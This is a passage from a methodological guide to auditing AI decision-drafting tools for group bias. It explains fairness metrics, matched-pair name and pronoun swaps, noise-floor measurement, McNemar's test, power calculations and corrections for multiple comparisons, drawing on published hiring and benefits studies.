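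An extractor with good average accuracy may still lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 text-coding tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and labels from small models for half. A researcher who chose the model and prompt after seeing the results could have produced a false positive for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect. Current models are stronger, but an auditor can still be tempted to try another prompt, so the extractor and its instructions should be finalized before the auditor looks at any group results. Discordant pairs (matched pairs whose two versions received different decisions) determine the result, so people should then read all of them,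 along with a random sample of the rest.

### Fairness formulas and what they require

Once each draft has a recorded decision, the auditor can compare groups. In the formulas below, P(award | eligible, group A) means the share of eligible people in group A whose drafts recommend an award.

Selection-rate parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(award | group A) = P(award | group B)

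It needs a population of real cases and each person's group. The drafts supply the decisions, but the group data usually have to come from elsewhere. The impact ratio, which New York City's bias audits report, uses the same information:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

The four-fifths test, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

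Equal error rates, or equalised odds, require the tool to make both kinds of mistake equally often in each group:

P(refusal | eligible, group A) = P(refusal | eligible, group B)

P(award | ineligible, group A) = P(award | ineligible, group B)

This needs a correct answer for every case. A draft cannot supply it, because the draft's answer is the thing under test.

The following hypothetical example shows why the choice of formula matters.

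| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Eligible people | 640 | 600 |
| Eligible people awarded benefits | 580 | 480 |
| Ineligible people awarded benefits | 20 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 51% |
| Eligible people wrongly refused | 60 (9.4%) | 120 (20%) |
| Ineligible people wrongly awarded | 5.6% | 7.5% |

The impact ratio is 51 ÷ 60, or 0.85, which passes the four-fifths test. But the drafts wrongly refuse eligible people in group B more than twice as often as those in group A. At group A's error rate, about 56 eligible people in group B would have lost their appeals instead of 120.

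A tool that makes no mistakes can also fail an impact ratio test. If 64 percent of one group and 40 percent of another are eligible, perfectly accurate drafts have an impact ratio of 0.625. Unequal error rates do not by themselves prove disparate treatment either. One group's files might have more missing documents, which would make them harder to decide regardless of the claimant's name.

Calibration concerns the meaning of a stated probability. If a tool gives many people a 70 percent chance of being eligible, about 70 percent of them should be eligible in each group:

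P(eligible | score s, group A) = P(eligible | score s, group B) = s

Comparing calibration across groups requires a probability and a correct answer for each case, but free-text drafts rarely contain a probability. An auditor can ask the model for one, but that changes the task. The share of repeated runs that approve a file can't replace that probability, because a model can wrongly deny the same eligible person every time. A rough alternative is to rate how hedged each draft is and check whether drafts that sound certain are right equally often in each group.

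Even with complete data, an imperfect tool may be unable to satisfy every formula. For example, a tool might wrongly refuse 10 percent of eligible people and wrongly approve 5 percent of ineligible people in both groups. If 64 percent of the first group are eligible, 97 percent of its awards are correct. If only 40 percent of the second group are eligible, 92 percent of its awards are correct. An award is therefore less reliable evidence of eligibility in the second group, even though the error rates are equal.

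Counterfactual fairness asks whether the same person would have received the same decision with a different protected trait. The full definition requires a causal model of how the trait affected the rest of the person's life, including the jobs employers offered them. Audits normally test a narrower version that changes only the group signal in the file:

P(award | file with signal A) = P(award | same file with signal B)

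One fairness formula requires the model to reach the same decision in both cases of a matched pair, which the auditor creates by changing only the protected characteristic. The auditor extracts the decision from each draft and compares the two, without needing to know the correct decision. This formula is the closest to disparate treatment, although a model can satisfy it by making the same wrong decision in both cases.

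### Where a correct answer comes from

Benefits law often provides an answer to check against. A statute may set an earnings limit or a filing deadline, and an auditor can check from the file whether the claimant met it. Deciding whether a claimant had "good cause" for quitting takes more judgment. Several experienced referees can decide those cases independently, without seeing the draft or the claimant's name, and their decision can serve as the correct answer when they agree. If they disagree, the auditor can still use matched pairs, and a name is most likely to matter in these close cases.

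Old decisions are a weaker standard because they may contain the bias under investigation. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes research on hiring data in which classifiers looked fair under conventional measures but still had a 10 percent disparity once the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data.

In hiring, no statute identifies the best applicant, and an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, created pairs of CVs in which one candidate was known to be better, because that CV had all the relevant qualifications of the other plus at least one more. Nine models chose the better candidate 44 to 93 percent of the time when the CVs differed by one qualification, and 73 to 99 percent when they differed by three. Real applicants are seldom this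 easy to rank, since one may have more experience and another a better degree.

### Ranking people for homelessness services

Where there is no clear answer, an auditor can at least test whether a model's answers are consistent and whether they match established practice. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) did this using records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people experiencing homelessness in St. Louis. Two small models compared the questionnaire answers of pairs of households and chose which household in each pair should have priority for longer-term housing. The researchers sampled about 40 percent of the possible pairs, combined the choices into a ranking and repeated the process.

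The two rankings from the same model often had little in common, with correlations from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Some of this instability may come from the random sampling of pairs. The models' rankings also had almost no correlation with the official vulnerability scores (−0.20 to 0.22).

The evidence on agreement with caseworkers is indirect, because the researchers knew only which households had received intensive housing help. They calculated how often a ranking would place a random recipient above a random non-recipient, where 50 percent is chance. The models scored 51 to 62 percent. The main official tool scored 69 percent for single adults but was close to chance for families and young people. Receiving help also depended on whether suitable housing was available, so a good ranking might still score poorly. The researchers kept the confidential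 records on their own computers, so they used small models, which are much weaker than current ones.

In a follow-up, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separated two kinds of consistency. One is whether repeated runs give similar rankings. The other is whether the choices within a run fit together. A model that puts household A above B, B above C and C above A has produced a circular triad, which no ranking can respect. The coefficient of consistency measures how common these are:

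ζ = 1 − (circular triads found ÷ the maximum possible)

Llama had the highest ζ of three models on all four datasets, which included emergency patients, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. A model can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. Pokharel and colleagues caution that neither measure can detect perfectly consistent bias.

These studies did not compare racial or other protected groups. But a nearly random ranking would tend to give every group the same average position, so an audit that compared average ranks could show no bias even if the tool were useless.

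### When poor judgment looks like fairness

A tool that denied every appeal would satisfy several of the formulas above, because both selection rates would be zero, all eligible people in both groups would be denied, and there would be no discordant pairs. Equal results are therefore reassuring only if the tool can distinguish strong cases from weak ones.

Webster found a real example among 13 versions of eight AI products. The free, fast version of Grok gave a finance CV the same average score whatever race or sex its name suggested, and did the same for a human resources CV. Webster then removed the names and submitted CVs for jobs they did not match. For a human resources job, Grok scored the matching CV 92, a CV from a bank call-centre manager 92 and the finance CV 89. ChatGPT's fast version gave the same three CVs 83, 61 and 24.

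Another test used two service-industry CVs with no relevant experience for a finance director job. Grok scored the ordinary one 15 and the one stuffed with misused finance terms 92. It was responding to vocabulary, so its equal scores for different names were poor evidence of fair judgment. Webster tested products from 2025 on only a few CVs, but the same problem could occur with any model.

A model that often declines to choose between candidates can look fair even if it fails to recognize when one is better qualified. In Castleman and colleagues' results, Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined to choose between two equally qualified software engineering candidates 96 percent of the time. When one candidate had an extra qualification, it picked the better one only 44 to 50 percent of the time, and most of its errors were refusals to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to choose between equal candidates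 95 percent of the time, but identified the better candidate 87 to 93 percent of the time.

A competent model can still be unfair. The fast version of Gemini was not misled by the finance terms in Webster's test, but it scored the weakest CV 8 to 24 points lower on average when the CV included a name.

An appeals office can test the model's competence by taking a file with undisputed good cause and removing the fact that establishes it. The recommendation should change from approval to denial. If it doesn't, the office learns little from getting the same recommendation when it changes the applicant's name.

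## Building pairs of cases that differ only in a sign of group membership

Since about 1970, social scientists have sent employers matched pairs of fictitious job applications that are equally strong but suggest applicants of different races, and counted the replies. An audit of a drafting tool uses the same method but tests the tool instead of an employer.

### Two field experiments on employers

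The best-known experiment ran in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious CVs. They adapted real CVs, removing the names and moving the work histories from one city to the other. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker CVs. In each pair, they randomly gave one CV a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

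Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Stronger CVs increased the rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names. An experiment with only weak CVs would therefore have found a smaller gap.

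Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used the same method on a much larger scale. They sent about 84,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, usually eight per job, in pairs with one Black and one white name. Companies contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that pools several offices or kinds of claim could likewise miss gaps that cancel each other out.

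An employer who received the same CV under two names would notice, so the CVs in these experiments also differed in other details. The researchers relied on random assignment to balance those details across thousands of applications. A model that processes each file in a separate session has no record of the other version, so an auditor can change only the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used the name lists from both experiments to build four pairs of invented candidates for each of about 6,000 real job postings. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Any difference in the model's output within a pair must come from the name or the model's randomness.

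### From base files to a full set of pairs

The auditor first chooses base files, the case files used to make all the versions. In 83 percent of the advertisements that Bertrand and Mullainathan answered, employers called back none of the applicants, so those advertisements showed no difference by race. For the same reason, a benefits audit needs many close cases, where a name is most likely to matter. The auditor should report results for these cases separately from results for a random sample of the office's ordinary work.

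Some clear cases are useful as controls. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) includes candidates who do not match the job, so that the audit can also detect a signal that wrongly helps a candidate. Most of these researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

Next, the auditor chooses the signals of group membership, such as names, and makes a version of every file with each one. With eight names for each of two groups, 60 base files become 960 versions. Each file appears under all 16 names, so neither group can end up with stronger cases by chance. Testing race and sex together takes four groups and 1,920 versions, but it can reveal a penalty that falls on only one combination, such as Black women.

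Finally, the auditor checks that nothing else has changed. Text-comparison software can list every difference between two versions, and after a name swap the list should contain only names. This check matters most when a language model wrote the versions. Yashwant and colleagues warn that a model asked to add a demographic detail may also alter the candidate's apparent qualifications. They recommend writing the neutral CVs first and adding the signals in a separate step. They also recommend writing the CVs with a different model family from the one that scores them, because a model may favour its own style.

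A base file can also contain an unintended group signal. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for such signals in the everyday scenarios they used to test AI agents. Two researchers read each scenario and tried to guess which trait it tested. Both guessed correctly for 40 scenarios, which they then reviewed together, and they dropped 26 of them. An auditor can hide the name and pronouns in a base file and ask colleagues to guess the claimant's group. If they are right much more often than chance, the file contains another signal, which will conflict with the name in some versions.

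### Choosing names

An audit needs several names for each group, so that one unusual name is less likely to determine the result. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers called back 9.6 percent of applicants named Ebony and 7.9 percent of those named Emily, so a test with only these two names would have found an advantage for the Black applicant. Callback rates for the Black women's names ranged from 2.2 percent for Aisha to 9.6 percent for Ebony, though much of this variation could be chance, since there were only about 200 CVs per woman's name.

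A name also has to suggest the intended group. Bertrand and Mullainathan took their names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each one. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as Black, even though they were much more common among Black babies.

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, tested 160 Black and white first names on 7,881 people in the US. Respondents recognised Black names as Black 75 percent of the time without a surname, 82.5 percent with a typically Black surname and 66.5 percent with a typically white one. The mothers' education made a larger difference. Respondents recognised 91.8 percent of the Black names that the least educated mothers tended to choose, but only 59.5 percent of those that the most educated mothers chose. Mothers' education differs even between names like DaQuan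 and Jabari, where about 92 percent of the New York children with each name have Black mothers. Of the mothers who chose Jabari, 57 percent had been to college, compared with 13 percent of those who chose DaQuan.

Choosing names to signal race involves a trade-off. If people often misread the names, the audit will understate the gap. For example, if a tool approves claimants 10 percentage points less often when a name suggests that they are Black, but only 60 percent of the names chosen suggest this, the audit will find a gap of 6 points. But the most recognisable Black names may also suggest poverty, and then the auditor cannot tell whether the tool is responding to race or class.

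Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether class could explain their result. If it did, names more common among children of educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each race and sex. Those names tended to receive fewer callbacks in all four groups, though the relationship was never statistically significant. Kline and colleagues also detected no difference between first names of the same race and sex. Butler and Homola defend the method in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, using an audit with many different names. These results concern people's responses, so an auditor should repeat the check on the tool by comparing approval rates for names that suggest the same race but different classes.

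Names also suggest age and other social and personal characteristics. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 such characteristics and found wide differences even among names associated with the same race and gender. Johfre (2020) found that most of 228 American names suggested an age, and that people were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white than as Black. Birth records do not solve this problem, because the age a name suggests often differs from the actual average age of the people who have it.

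A name can also sound foreign, so a benefits tool that asks for proof of immigration status more often under one set of names may be responding to presumed citizenship. This could still be disparate treatment based on national origin, but the office would need to fix a different part of the tool. *Validated Names Selection* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides 600 full names that 4,026 US respondents rated for race, citizenship, income and education. An auditor can use these ratings to choose Black and white names that suggest similar income and education.

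American ratings of names may not apply in a British benefits office, where the groups and naming habits differ. The ratings also describe what people perceive, while the audit tests a model, so the auditor can ask the model in separate runs which group each name suggests. A correct answer shows that the model can detect the signal, but not that the signal affects its decisions.

### Signals other than names

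An explicit statement, such as "the claimant is a Black woman", avoids most of these problems. But few case files contain such a sentence, and a model may treat it as a warning to be careful about race. The tool could then handle the test file differently from ordinary files. Disguised tests try to reduce this risk by varying other details too. If the office's form has a box for ethnicity, the auditor can change the answer there, which tests a signal that the tool receives in practice.

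Pronouns and titles are convenient signals of sex because they are common in files and have few other associations. They can also signal gender identity. Kline and colleagues listed "they/them" on some CVs and "he/him" or "she/her" on others, and found no significant effect from the gender-neutral pronouns. But only about 4 percent of the applications listed them, so the estimate was less precise than the estimate for race.

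Club memberships and volunteering can suggest sexual orientation, religion or ethnicity, but they also reflect a person's interests and skills. This is partly why Bertrand and Mullainathan used names instead. Kline and colleagues listed an LGBTQ school club for some applicants and a political or academic club for others, which let them separate the effect of the LGBTQ club from the effect of listing any club. They found no significant penalty for the LGBTQ club.

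Dialect matters most in hearings, where a transcript preserves how a claimant speaks. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues gave earlier models matched texts in African American English and standard American English. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials, although the texts never mentioned race. A dialect swap is harder to build than a name swap because it changes many words and can alter the evidence. In African American English, "he be working nights" means he regularly works nights, while "he is working nights" could refer to this week only. Someone who speaks both varieties should check that the two versions in each pair contain the same facts.

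### Whether deleting names solves the problem

An office that finds that a model's results differ by name may remove names from its files. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested what differences can remain without names. They generated 100 CVs without names for real job advertisements in Singapore, each with a small weakness so that a model's score could rise as well as fall. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. They made five versions of each CV for each of the eight groups, which gave 4,000 CVs plus the 100 originals.

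Models could easily tell which group the details suggested, scoring 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for gender on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. One model identified ethnicity almost as well when languages were the only detail left. Removing the languages too lowered its score from about 0.97 to 0.13. Identifying gender depended mostly on hobbies and activities.

The details also affected the results. In one test, 18 models compared each altered CV with its original. The win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Across the models, CVs suggesting Chinese men had an average rank of 1.3 out of 8, and those suggesting Indian candidates ranked near the bottom. In a second test, the models scored each CV separately. All 41 versions for a job should have tied for the top score, but on average a group's CVs reached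 it for only about 30 percent of jobs. CVs suggesting Malay women ranked lowest. Asking for a short explanation before the answer slightly increased the average gap in both tests, though some models improved.

Some of these details might be relevant to a job, as a robotics club could suggest technical skill. The researchers therefore ran a version in which only the languages differed, and the Chinese-associated CV still won most often in all four models they tested. None of the advertisements required a particular language, although Mandarin could be useful with customers in a city where three-quarters of people are Chinese.

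The study shows that removing names is not always enough, but removing them may still help. Tan and colleagues did not compare the same CVs with and without names, and they deliberately chose strong stereotypes that real CVs may lack. An office can test its own anonymised files by asking a model to guess each person's group, changing the details that revealed it, and checking whether the decisions change.

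### Swapping a trait in a long case record

A name may appear only once or twice on a one-page CV, but a social care record can run to hundreds of pages, with the name in emails, scanned letters and notes by several people. Changing the person's race may also require changing the names of parents and children, the languages the family speaks at home or their place of worship. Each change adds another signal, so the auditor should list the changes and make them the same way in every file.

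Researchers have swapped the sex of people in English social care records, which takes more than replacing every "she" with "he". "Her" becomes "his" in "her manager" but "him" in "moved her". Pronouns that refer to someone else, such as a daughter, nurse or manager, must stay the same. The invented benefits file below shows how a seemingly small mistake can ruin a pair.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
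| Original | Ms Laura Hughes, 34, packed orders in a warehouse for three years. In March her manager moved her to night shifts. She has a six-year-old son, and her partner also works nights. She asked twice for day shifts and then resigned. "I told him I couldn't leave my boy alone," she said. |
| Clean swap | Mr Mark Hughes, 34, packed orders in a warehouse for three years. In March his manager moved him to night shifts. He has a six-year-old son, and his partner also works nights. He asked twice for day shifts and then resigned. "I told him I couldn't leave my boy alone," he said. |
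| Faulty swap | Mr Mark Hughes, 34, packed orders in a warehouse for three years. In March his manager moved him to night shifts. He has a six-year-old son, and his wife also works nights. He asked for day shifts and then resigned. "I told her I couldn't leave my boy alone," he said. |

The faulty version changes the manager to a woman and makes the claimant married, but its more serious error is omitting the word "twice". A claimant who asked repeatedly for other shifts has a stronger case for good cause, so if the tool approves Laura and denies Mark, the auditor cannot tell whether it responded to his sex or to his weaker evidence. The auditor can also reverse the swap in the new version and compare the result with the original, which here would show that "twice" is missing.

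The auditor can avoid another problem by writing "partner" or "spouse" in both versions. If Laura had a husband, Mark would have a husband too, and the pair would test sexual orientation as well as sex. Changing the husband to a wife would alter the sex of a second person.

Medical history also has to be plausible for both sexes. A hysterectomy would not normally fit the male version of a file, but both versions could refer to "abdominal surgery" with the same recovery time, provided the type of operation has no bearing on the claim. Some facts are possible for both sexes but much less common for one, such as a father giving up work to care for a baby alone. A model may respond to the unusual story as well as to the claimant's sex, so results are easier to interpret when the base file uses facts that are common for both.

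In other files, the trait is part of the case, so changing it would create a different case. Examples are a claim for maternity pay, a complaint of racial harassment and an asylum claim based on ethnic persecution. The auditor should exclude these files and report how many there were and what they concerned. Excluding cases that depend on sex is likely to remove more women's cases than men's, and the audit will not show how the tool treats claims involving pregnancy. Outcome data or expert review can fill some of these gaps.

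### The objection that race cannot be changed on its own

Matched pairs fit the test for discrimination in *Bostock*, which changes one thing at a time. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, argues that this is the wrong way to think about racial discrimination.

Kohler-Hausmann objects to the usual model, which treats race as a property that an experimenter could switch while leaving the rest of the person unchanged. She argues that social meanings and practices make racial categories what they are, so the problem goes beyond the practical difficulty of changing someone's race. On this view, a person's neighbourhood, way of speaking and how others have treated them may be part of what it means to belong to a racial group in a particular society. Holding all of them fixed can remove much of what the test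 was supposed to study.

She also argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes an action and judges it. A measured difference therefore cannot establish discrimination without an explanation of what the category means socially and why it is unfair to treat people in that way.

Suppose a benefits tool flags every claimant from a certain housing estate as possibly dishonest, and local people strongly associate that estate with Black residents. Changing a claimant's name from Emily to Lakisha while keeping the address would show no difference, because the tool would flag both versions. Kohler-Hausmann's argument is a reason to question whether that result clears the tool of racial discrimination. An auditor could also change the address, but would then need to decide whether the address is a group signal or a separate fact about the claimant,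 which text-comparison software cannot determine.

The usual defense of matched pairs is that they measure the response to a signal of race, so they do not need to change anyone's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that, strictly speaking, their results concern how racially distinctive a name sounds. This defense works particularly well for language models, because a model receives only text and an auditor can change a name while keeping every other word the same.

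However, an auditor who gives this reply can no longer claim that the test measures the whole effect of race. Only 18.9 percent of Black children in Gaddis's New York birth data had distinctively Black first names, so a tool's response to those names may not represent how it treats most Black claimants. A finding of no difference applies only to the signals tested. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) also challenge the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. This practice could lead courts to accept or dismiss discrimination claims on the basis of such studies.

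For an auditor, the objection is strongest when the test finds no difference. If a tool denies Lakisha's appeal and approves Emily's on the same evidence, the office would struggle to find a fair reason, even if Lakisha's name also suggested her class. If the tool denies both appeals because of the address they share, swapping the names doesn't help decide whether the address rule is racial, and the office has to justify the rule itself.

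## Running the pairs and calculating the result

The auditor can separate the effect of a group signal from the model's randomness only by planning the run in advance.

### The run in six steps

1. Freeze the system. The auditor records the exact model version, the company hosting it, the full prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. One model can behave differently under different settings. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave models descriptions of patients in pain. One DeepSeek model offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often when they switched on its reasoning mode.

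2. Test the tool as the office uses it, with the same prompt, search database and other software. The database's contents should stay fixed during the audit, but the search should run separately for each version, because a different name may bring up different earlier cases.

3. Write down the main test before seeing any results. This includes the outcome, the groups, the number of pairs and the rules for excluding files, along with the analysis code. Young and Matthews looked at interim results while testing their code and saw one adjusted p-value move from 0.064 to 0.044, across the usual 0.05 threshold, although its data had not changed. Their program had drawn different random numbers after they added another model, so they rewrote it.

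4. Run the files in random order, each in a new session. If all the versions with white names run on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, an unannounced model update could look like racial bias. When a tool compares several candidates or picks from a list, the auditor should also vary the order in which they appear. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, swapped two answer options in a bias benchmark and found that this changed between 0 and 73 percent of choices, depending on the model.

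5. Rerun identical files, ideally about ten times for each version, to measure the noise floor. These reruns should be mixed in with the others so that they run under the same conditions.

6. Log every refusal and unreadable output by group, and save the original text. If the tool refuses a file, the auditor should retry it with exactly the same wording. In a small pilot for Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, a model declined a request about the reference patients, and the researchers reissued it with an added explanation. They then had to discard the comparisons for two of the six outcomes, because the patient's description was no longer the only difference.

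McNemar's test, the usual test for matched pairs, needs a decision for both versions in a pair, so a refusal removes the whole pair. The auditor should therefore also compare refusal rates between groups and repeat the analysis with refusals counted as "not approved". Young and Matthews had only 70 invalid answers out of 58,080 and found no sign that they depended on the patient's race or sex. With so few invalid answers, they could have detected only a large imbalance.

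### Measuring the noise floor

If the tool approves a file in seven of ten identical runs and denies it in the other three, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain one approval and one denial, so the file's noise floor is 21 ÷ 45, or 47 percent. A file that gets the same answer every time has a floor of zero. The overall floor is the average across files.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients, and its decisions differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons. This noise floor varied by decision. It was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care but 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled substances, for which the prompt gave no criteria. An auditor should therefore measure the floor separately for each outcome and check that the noisiest outcomes are well defined. Most of the noise came from a minority of contested decisions,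 so the floor may be higher in a benefits audit, which deliberately includes many close cases.

A shortlist can change considerably between runs even when individual decisions rarely do. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored the same 572 CVs seven times with GPT-6 Luna. The model's "fit" or "not fit" label differed from the CV's usual label 5.6 percent of the time. But on average, each run left out about 30 percent of the candidates whose average scores put them in the top five.

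Comparing the share of discordant pairs with the noise floor is a poor way to find bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why with a formula for yes-or-no decisions:

expected share of discordant pairs = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference in approval probability)²

Suppose the tool approves a file 60 percent of the time under one name and 50 percent under another. Two runs under the same name disagree 48 percent of the time for the first name and 50 percent for the second, so the average noise floor is 49 percent. Changing the name adds only the square of the gap in approval rates, 0.10², or 1 percentage point, so 50 percent of pairs are discordant. An auditor who compared 50 percent with 49 percent would probably see no problem, even though the approval rates differ by 10 percentage points.

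The direction of the disagreements is much more informative than their number. In 30 percent of pairs, only the version with the first name is approved, and in 20 percent, only the version with the second name is. If the disagreements were only noise, the two outcomes would be about equally common. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out across types of case, so the auditor should also check the main types separately.

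### McNemar's test

If both versions of a file win, or both lose, the pair adds nothing to the difference between the groups' approval rates. That difference comes entirely from the discordant pairs:

gap = (b − c) ÷ N

b is the number of pairs in which only the first group's version gets the favorable decision, c is the number in which only the second group's version does, and N is the total number of pairs.

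If the name has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either group, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If there were no real effect, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. Researchers call such a result statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Gao and colleagues published the counts for GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model and the only one in their audit that significantly favoured white names. It gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it chose only the candidate with the white name 953 times and only the candidate with the Black name 443 times.

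gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6

The "− 1" is a continuity correction, which makes the test slightly more conservative. The result is far above 3.84. In 1,396 fair coin tosses, the number of heads would usually be within a few dozen of 698, so 953 heads would be almost impossible by chance.

The correction makes little difference here, since the statistic without it is 186.3, but it matters more in small audits. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares five versions of the test and advises against the corrected version and the standard exact one, because both miss too many real differences. It recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. If seven of eight discordant pairs favour the same group, the exact p-value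 is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. Whether that result is significant depends on the test used, which is another reason to choose the test in advance.

### How many pairs the audit needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real gap of a given size. Auditors often aim for 80 percent. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* gives a 1987 formula by the statistician R. J. Connor, which for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level is:

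n = [1.96 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − g²)]² ÷ g²

Here, d is the share of discordant pairs and g is the gap to detect. For GPT-3.5-turbo, d was 5.8 percent, so detecting a gap of 1 percentage point (g = 0.01) takes about 4,550 independent pairs. The table shows how this number changes with d and g.

| Gap to detect | Pairs needed if 5.8% are discordant | Pairs needed if 20% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
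| 0.5 points | 18,200 | 62,800 |
| 1 point | 4,550 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 1,140 | 3,920 |
| 5 points | 180 | 630 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. More noise also raises the number needed, so an audit of close cases needs more pairs to detect a gap of the same size, although the gap may be larger in those cases.

The auditor can estimate the share of discordant pairs from a pilot, but a very small pilot is unreliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimated a noise floor of 13.6 percent from four cases and 8.7 percent from 16. An audit planned with the second estimate would need 57 percent more cases than one planned with the first to collect the same number of discordant pairs.

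Another way to reduce noise is to run each version five times and use the majority decision. This removed 39 percent of the noise floor in Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model. But the office relies on single drafts, so it is better to compare each version's share of approvals across all its runs.

Testing whether a name affected one person's case requires repeated runs. If the tool approves a file 70 percent of the time under one name and 55 percent under another, detecting that difference with 80 percent power takes about 160 runs of each version. That many runs may be worthwhile in a lawsuit but would be too expensive for every file in a large audit.

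### Why pairs from the same file count for less

The sample size formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs built from the same base file are not, because they share the same facts. If names matter more when a claimant's evidence is vague, all the pairs from one vague file may favour the same group. A common approximation for the number of independent pairs is:

effective number of pairs = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

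In this formula, n is the number of pairs, m is the number from each base file, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a file, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose an auditor builds 4,550 pairs from 60 base files, or about 76 from each. Even if ρ is only 0.05, those pairs give about as much information as 960 independent pairs. Adding more names to the same files would help much less than adding new files.

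A cluster bootstrap takes this into account when calculating the uncertainty of the gap. With 60 base files, it works as follows:

1. Draw 60 files at random from the original 60, putting each one back after drawing it. Some files will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the pairs from every file drawn, and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the gaps.

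Gao and colleagues did this with their 6,006 job postings, each with four pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the range was 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points. Treating all 24,024 pairs as independent gives the same range, so the clustering hardly mattered. It can matter much more with 76 pairs per file. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

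If an audit uses too few base files, no result can be statistically significant. Young and Matthews used six cases in one part of their study. The strongest possible result, with all six favouring the same group, would happen by chance 2 times in 64, or about 3 percent of the time. But they were comparing seven groups of patients with white men, so after correction the smallest p-value had to be below about 0.7 percent. Six cases could not produce a p-value that low, however many times they ran each one. They would have needed at least nine cases, all favouring the same group.

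Using only a few names causes a similar problem. Young and Matthews used two names for white men. In one model, other patients' pain ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. The gap between white men and other patients probably had more to do with one name than with race. An auditor can check for this by removing each name in turn and recalculating the gap.

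### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit of four groups, three types of case and three outcomes makes 36 comparisons. Even if the tool is unbiased, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5 percent level, assuming the comparisons are independent. An auditor who reported only that result would be presenting chance variation as discrimination.

There are several ways to correct for this. Suppose four comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.300.

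- The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.0125. Only the first result passes.
- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 4, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The first two results pass.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/4, the next with 0.05 × 2/4 and so on. It accepts the largest p-value that passes and all smaller ones, so three results pass.

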